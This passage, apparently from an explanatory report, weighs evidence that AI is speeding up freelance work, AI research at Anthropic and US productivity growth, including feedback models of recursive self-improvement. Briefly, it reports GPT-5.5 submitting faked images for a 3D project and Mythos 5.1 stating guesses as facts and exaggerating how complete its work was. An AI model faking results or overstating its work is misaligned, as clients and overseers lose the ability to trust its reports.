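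Part of the improvement comes from how testers set up the agents and how much they spend. In the July round, a second agent acted as the client and sent work back until it approved the result. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had $50. A firm could do the same, so neither difference makes the score less real. US export controls interrupted that test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

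The index also casts doubt on the reasoning behind Barak's fast case. In programming, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the index's wider range of work. If length doesn't predict difficulty, AI's ability to complete longer coding tasks is little evidence of how fast the human share of tasks will shrink in architecture or animation.

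Checking is also still a weak link. AI judges tested for the index overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images for one 3D modelling project, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell. A client who hires an agent that succeeds 41% of the time still has to find out which projects succeeded and pay a person to do the rest.

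Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. Epoch AI built a set of tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about 65% of the requirements. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But when a colleague ran a similar test in February, AI failed every task.

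People also still find paid work in the market that the index samples. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study done with Upwork, finds that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours than others. That fits with clients using AI to take on bigger jobs, though OpenAI has an interest in the result.

Every project in the index begins and ends as computer files, so the index leaves out all physical work, such as patient care, construction, cooking and deliveries. It also leaves out most of what people do with each other, such as calming an angry customer or managing a team. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that such tasks are only part of most jobs. By Jones and Tonetti's rough split, about half of US workers' pay goes to jobs that nobody could do remotely,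 and even an index score of 100% would not cover those jobs.

Barak knows of no comparable data on how fast the tasks that robots can do are getting longer, but sees no fundamental reason why robots should lag far behind other AI. Robots cost more to scale up, though, because someone has to build each one, while a firm can copy software for almost nothing.

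## How much do coding agents speed up AI research itself?

Coding agents can speed up their own development, whereas a power loom speeds up weaving but doesn't help engineers design looms. The people who build coding agents spend much of their time writing code to prepare data, run experiments and train models, so a better agent helps them finish the next one sooner, and that one helps them again. Copying the new agent costs almost nothing, and the company can start using it before any customer does. If a constant-factor gain can lead to further gains anywhere, AI research is the most likely place.

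The end point would be an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help, which AI companies call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

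Agents do best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

The evidence on research judgement is thinner. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because the sample included only wrong turns, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement in general.

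Anthropic was producing eight times as much code, but in April its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described the effect on the company's overall progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling. Most of the acceleration came in engineering rather than research judgement.

### From code to research output

Kwa estimated what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. This is his personal view, and he says others at METR disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that agents speed up nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is 1, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.83, times the output.

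In the uplift formula for a developer's week, the result depended heavily on σ. Here it barely does, because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which already reflects how they chose to spend their time. If M is the increase in code, g the speed-up in coding and U the uplift, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 gives these combinations:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift per researcher |
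|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is worth little without more of everything else, people cut back on coding. Producing eight times the code would then require agents to make coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code substitutes well for other work, people spend most of the week coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. These two effects happen to cancel almost exactly near eightfold, so the estimate there barely depends on σ. If staff had merged 50 times as much code, the estimate would be 7.1 at σ = 1 but only 3.7 at σ = 0.5.

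The assumed share of the week that coding used to take matters much more. At σ = 1, the uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

Kwa then assumes that agents speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, if routine code used to take 90% of coding time, agents might make that part 9.4 times as fast and the rest only 2.1 times as fast. Under this assumption, the uplift is 2.3 to 2.7.

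The estimate could fall below 2 if AI writes wordier code. METR's early-2025 trial gives an uncertain range for how many more lines AI uses to do the same job. At the middle of that range, 1.83 times as many, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the estimate should be cut further. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5-fold, which at σ = 1 makes researchers 1.6 times as productive. Rush finds a doubling plausible but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one measure.

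Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Agents also help with other work, and if they make it even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.2. His central estimate is about 2.5.

### How much do chips limit research?

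A researcher with twice as many ideas still needs chips to test them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a formula for this:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

A 2.83-fold gain in labour with the same chips gives 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times the progress. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain in labour. This largely reconciles Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's April statement. For the first quarter of 2026, when code per person had risen 5.8-fold, the same method gives 2.4 times the output per researcher and 1.6 times the progress.

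Greenblatt's formula puts no upper limit on the speedup because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing. If the two are complements, a limited supply of chips caps the speedup. The table holds computing fixed and keeps the same weights.

| Gain in research labour | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
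| No limit | no limit | 2.2 |

At today's gains the two columns are close together, so it is hard to tell from current data which is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in 2025 using data from four AI companies. They got about 2.6 with one method and roughly zero with another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The first estimate implies that more researchers can make up for scarce chips, while the second implies that they can't at all.

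Computing is growing, however, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes progress about 1.6 times faster each year, even if researchers become no more productive. The cap matters most if AI labour starts growing much faster than companies can buy chips. Anthropic's June post lists chip production and the electricity grid among the things that might stall progress, though the company doubts that progress will stall.

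### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number per model. Steady progress appears as a straight line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, interprets the data as a one-time upward shift of the line with Mythos Preview, followed by improvement at the old rate. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of the rate of progress caused by AI, but it was less confident of this than before and reported early signs of possible acceleration.

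METR reached a different conclusion two months later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

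The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit agents best. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers.

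METR's and Anthropic's findings conflict less than they appear to. The Mythos Preview jump falls within the period METR measured, and a jump worth a year of progress would make progress that year look twice as fast, whatever happened afterwards. The table shows progress under three assumptions about what follows, measured in years at the old pace.

| Time since October 2025 | One-off jump, then the old pace | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles every year |
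|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 years | 4 | 6 | 14 |

After one year, nobody can tell apart the columns for a level effect, a growth effect and explosive growth. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks that a computer can check. This is a hint that progress is not returning to its old pace.

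The argument matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly one of the reasons. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version had a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. By early November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

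Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. So does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) to the company's decision not to declare it crossed for Mythos 5.2. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning, and the dispute is mostly over who should bear the burden of proof.

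Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but companies also use chips to test ideas. If agents double what researchers can do, a sensible company will want to double the chips for their experiments too. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both doubles progress, while doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. The extra chips may still be a consequence of better agents, but Anthropic has to pay for them, so its budget and suppliers limit how fast this part of the loop can run.

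### When would the loop sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of AI research is a finite gain. AI software will keep accelerating by itself only if each doubling of its quality makes the next one quicker. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That result depends on this kind of compounding.

The simplest case is a company whose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements have already been made, so the next doubling needs more research. Economists compare these two effects using r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research labour done so far doubles. In the idea equation, r is λ divided by β.

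The feedback loop speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. At r = 2 with λ = 1, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but the loop still amplifies progress from other sources, with a 1% improvement eventually becoming 2% through feedback.

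Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated in 2025 that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress could therefore either speed up or slow down. Even at 1.2, it would speed up gently at first, with each doubling taking about 11% less time than the last. Scarce computing also lowers r. If doubling both labour and chips would bring 1.5 doublings of software, Greenblatt's weights imply that doubling labour alone would bring only about 0.8, too few for progress to speed up. And r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to how much work software can get out of the same chips.

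AI companies are also some way from the simple case, because people still do part of the research. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research. In a June post, Anthropic predicts that review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

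Anthropic disputes the objection that human judgement will hold everything back. It argues that breakthrough ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. That is plausible for the next few models, but the argument would be weaker if the easy fixes ran out and the field needed another breakthrough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff have so far seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

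### From the AI company to the economy

Even if the loop makes AI software a thousand times better in a few years, GDP would rise far less, because weak links such as physical work would still limit growth.

Bottlenecks can shift quickly, as has already happened in computer security. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The bottleneck then became patching them, so a model that found a hundred thousand would have lengthened the queue for patches.

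A fast feedback loop in AI research would matter far more if it let AI take over new kinds of work, for example by designing better robots. But hospitals and builders would have to trust those robots before using them. An AI company can install a better agent on its own computers in an afternoon, while other industries change more slowly.

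## Do national statistics show growth speeding up?

American output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since the Second World War. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for US businesses outside farming:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
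| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year for nearly seven years, which has left it about 5% higher than if it had grown 1.5% a year. Growth of 2.3% is a speed-up compared with the 2010s, which were unusually slow, but it is close to normal for the past 80 years.

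The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but it is an annual rate. Output per hour rose about 1.2% in those three months, half of the whole year's gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated 3.6% for the quarter, and almost all of the revision came from a higher estimate of output. Its earlier article, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported the lower yearly figure. A year earlier, productivity for all businesses grew at a similar rate, about 4.6%, but two quarters after that growth was close to zero.

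The same release puts the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, at 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Machines taking over tasks would lower the labour share, but so would higher profit margins, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% over the year. A sudden jump in output per hour also lowers the share until pay catches up. If machines did every job, the share would fall towards zero, far below 52.7%.

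### How much of the rise is better technology?

Labour productivity can rise because firms buy more equipment, as Bob's trench-digging firm did with its excavator. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) breaks down the 2.5% annual growth in business output per hour between early 2023 and mid-2026. More capital per worker and harder use of workers and machines contributed 1.3 points, nearly twice as much as in 2005–2022. TFP contributed 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 in 2005–2022 and 2.0 during the computer boom. TFP therefore accounts for only about 0.2 points of the one-point pick-up since 2005–2022.

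The latest readings are even weaker. When demand is strong, firms run their machines longer and people work harder, which raises output without any new technology. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series subtracts an estimate of this effect. The table gives annual rates for each quarter.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
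| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% |
| Harder use of workers and machines | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Adjusted TFP | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% |

Adjusted TFP fell 0.4% over the four quarters, while unadjusted TFP rose 1.1%. The fall would mean that American firms got slightly worse at turning labour and capital into output during an AI boom, which is hard to believe. The adjustment may be too large, or new data centres may count as capital before they produce much. True TFP growth is probably between the two figures, and the series doesn't yet include the third quarter's jump.

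Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that most of the pick-up in productivity has nothing to do with technology. He says many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and output per hour rose as they worked off that surplus. Industries that had held on to the most workers later cut hours the most. Output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year in the late 1990s, but since 2022 it has barely changed, and growth in hours has slowed instead.

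If Luck is right, the faster growth will end when the staff surplus is gone. But four years is a long time to spend working off extra staff, and in the latest quarter output rose at a 4.9% rate while hours stayed flat. The official count of hours may also be too low. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that the records statisticians use to correct their job counts leave out unauthorised immigrants, many of whom still work. If the share of hours missed had risen by one percentage point over three years, that would have added about 0.3 points a year to measured productivity growth.

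### Building data centres is different from using AI

Spending on data centres adds to GDP now, while using AI can raise GDP by increasing what people produce in an hour. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, sees the building boom pushing up demand and inflation today, with productivity gains still to come.

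In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Fed's model of the economy to estimate how much the data-centre build-out has raised GDP. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, roughly 1.3 points above the earlier trend. American firms import about three quarters of what the extra money buys, mostly chips and computers, and imports don't add to GDP. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, which matches the model's estimate. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

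Rising AI share prices have added about as much again, because they make households richer and households spend some of the gain. Furman's combined estimate is 0.6%. Some of the extra output came from more people working, so the boost to output per hour is smaller. The build-out has also pushed up interest rates, which discourages other investment. Private investment outside data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

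This kind of boost lasts only as long as the spending does. If the building stopped and the AI stock gains vanished, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. Furman cautions that this is one model, not the definitive truth. The estimate also leaves out whatever the new equipment helps people produce once it is running. Furman thinks that gain has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

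### Do industries that use AI grow faster?

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more confident. In February he argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" in which earlier spending on AI pays off (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Growth then nearly stopped in the first quarter of 2026 and jumped in the third, which neither confirms the claim nor rules it out.

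The timing makes it hard to attribute the faster growth to AI alone. In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson dates the pick-up to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release and when spending on AI was still small. He adds that AI may be contributing by now. Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the pick-up mostly reflects earlier causes.

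If AI were causing the pick-up in productivity growth, the sectors that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson compared how much each sector added to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 with what it added in 2007–2019. Sectors where more firms use AI tended to show a larger increase, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson calls dropping an inconvenient sector "thin statistical ice".

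*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points faster. This doesn't show that growth sped up, because industries such as software were already growing fast before they used generative AI. In the same paper, AI adoption explained less than 3% of the differences in how much industries had raised their contribution since the 2010s. Luck tested six measures of how exposed industries are to AI, and none predicted which industries had sped up by 2024.

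Other results are more favourable to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software publishers, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Gains from coding agents should appear first in this sector, but by Hulten's theorem, even a large gain in a small sector has little effect on national productivity. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) also finds, in its baseline model, that AI raises productivity. The estimate has to be indirect because the US national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

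Estimates of AI's contribution so far are small. Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of the 5% gain over the old pace. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* calculates that the time people save with generative AI could add 0.25 to 0.5 points to one year's growth. It calls this "almost certainly too generous", because the calculation assumes people put all the saved time to good use. Most of the industry comparisons end in 2024 or 2025, so they include very little of what coding agents have done since.

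### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" comes from the productivity J-curve, an idea that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson published in 2021. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train people, redesign jobs and change its processes. That effort is an investment, but standard accounts mostly don't record it as one, so they count the hours people spend on it but not what those hours produce.

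Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years, four of them stop making things and work out how to use AI. In year three they go back to their old jobs, and the new way of working lets the whole firm produce 3% more.

| Year | Output in the statistics | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 96 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 96 | 0% |
| 3 | 103 | 7.3% |
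| 4 | 103 | 0% |

The statistics show a slump in year one, although the four employees were building something useful. In year three, the statistics show a gain of 7.3%, more than half of which comes from people returning to their old work. The other 3% is partly a return on two years of effort, but all of it looks like a gain in efficiency because the statistics never counted that effort as capital. Someone who projected year three forward would badly overestimate the firm's future growth, because the reorganisation raised the level of its output but not its long-run growth rate.

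National statistics cover firms at every stage of AI adoption. Furman told Yicai that most American firms haven't really adopted AI yet, some have added staff to work out how to use it but aren't producing more, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. For earlier technologies, Syverson and the other two economists found that official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade.

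The J-curve is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to settle, because someone who expects AI to raise growth can explain weak growth as the early dip and strong growth as the later gains. Checking it would require measuring how much firms spend on reorganising, which the standard accounts don't do.

### How long would it take to know?

Growth in output per hour varies so much from quarter to quarter that a small change in its trend takes years to become visible. Over the five quarters to the third quarter of 2026, quarterly growth had a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 2 percentage points. Over longer historical periods, it has varied more.

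Averaging more quarters reduces the noise. With a standard deviation of s, the average of n quarters has a standard error of s/√n. A common rule is to take a rise seriously once it is twice the standard error. For a rise of δ points a year, that takes 4(s/δ)² quarters, or

years needed = (s/δ)²

A true rise will pass this test only about half the time by then, because luck can hide it. For a four-in-five chance, the wait is about twice as long. With s at 2 points:

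| Rise in yearly growth | Years until it equals twice the standard error | Years for a four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 1 point | 4 | 8 |
| 2 points | 1 | 2 |

If growth rose from 2% to 10%, a single quarter of data would be enough to show it. Only modest changes are hard to detect, and those are what most economists expect.

These waits are long enough to show that growth has risen, but not whether the rise will last. If growth rises by half a point for ten years and the rise then fades, the figures for those ten years look the same as they would under a permanent rise. The two cases differ only in later quarters, by half a point, so telling them apart takes about another 16 years, or 26 from the start. The calculation assumes that the old trend is known exactly and that each quarter is independent. Neither assumption is quite true, and long business cycles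 would probably lengthen the wait.

By this rule, detecting the 0.8-point rise over the 2007–2019 rate takes a little over six years of data, and nearly seven have passed since 2019. The rise is just large enough to take seriously, though the pandemic made those years unusually erratic. It would take 400 years to distinguish 2.3% from the postwar average of 2.2%.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model that assumes growth switches between fast and slow periods, and estimates the probability that the economy is now in a fast one. At the end of 2025 the probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model's results were also inconclusive, though a boom was under way. Mixed results now are therefore compatible with an early boom.

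Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, combine productivity data with measures such as pay and consumer spending, because a lasting rise in productivity should eventually show up there too. They say their model can detect a shift in the trend within a year or two. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, reports that staff at the St. Louis Fed used the same approach and put the chance of a fast period at 25% in early 2026. The last fast period ended after about nine years. Both models sort growth into rates the economy has reached before, so neither could identify a new, faster rate.

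Revisions to official statistics add to the uncertainty. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that these revisions often arrive several years late, but that later growth figures change economists' view of the trend the most.

Governments can't wait for conclusive statistics. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began including a productivity gain from AI in its forecasts. Luck estimates that if the recent pick-up reverses, the federal government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years. Musalem, who runs the St. Louis Fed, points out that Federal Reserve policymakers overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s and let inflation take hold.

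### Signs of a lasting change

Adjusted TFP would be better evidence than the headline figure. A construction boom can raise output per hour for years, but the effect should fade once equipment per worker stops growing. If adjusted TFP rose at 1.5% or 2% a year after data-centre spending had levelled off, technology would be the likelier cause. Convincing evidence would still require several such years, because the J-curve can exaggerate TFP too.

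Gains would also need to spread across industries. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by how much they added to productivity growth between mid-2022 and mid-2025. The weakest, together about 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance, so the rest supplied all the growth. Gains from a new technology may start out this concentrated, but if they stay in a few industries, those industries' share of spending will probably shrink, as farming's did. Breadth alone isn't enough, since electricity spread almost everywhere without changing the growth trend. In July, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed indicators for tracking whether growth moves beyond investment, and saw only limited signs of broad change in output and jobs.

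The clearest sign of a lasting speed-up would be fast growth that continues after AI adoption has levelled off. Suppose AI gives each firm that learns to use it a one-time 10% gain in productivity, and the share of such firms rises from 10% to 90% over 16 years. National productivity growth would be about half a percentage point a year higher during those years and then return to its old rate. By the simple rule, economists would need 16 years to become fairly sure that a half-point rise was real, and by then the boost would be ending.
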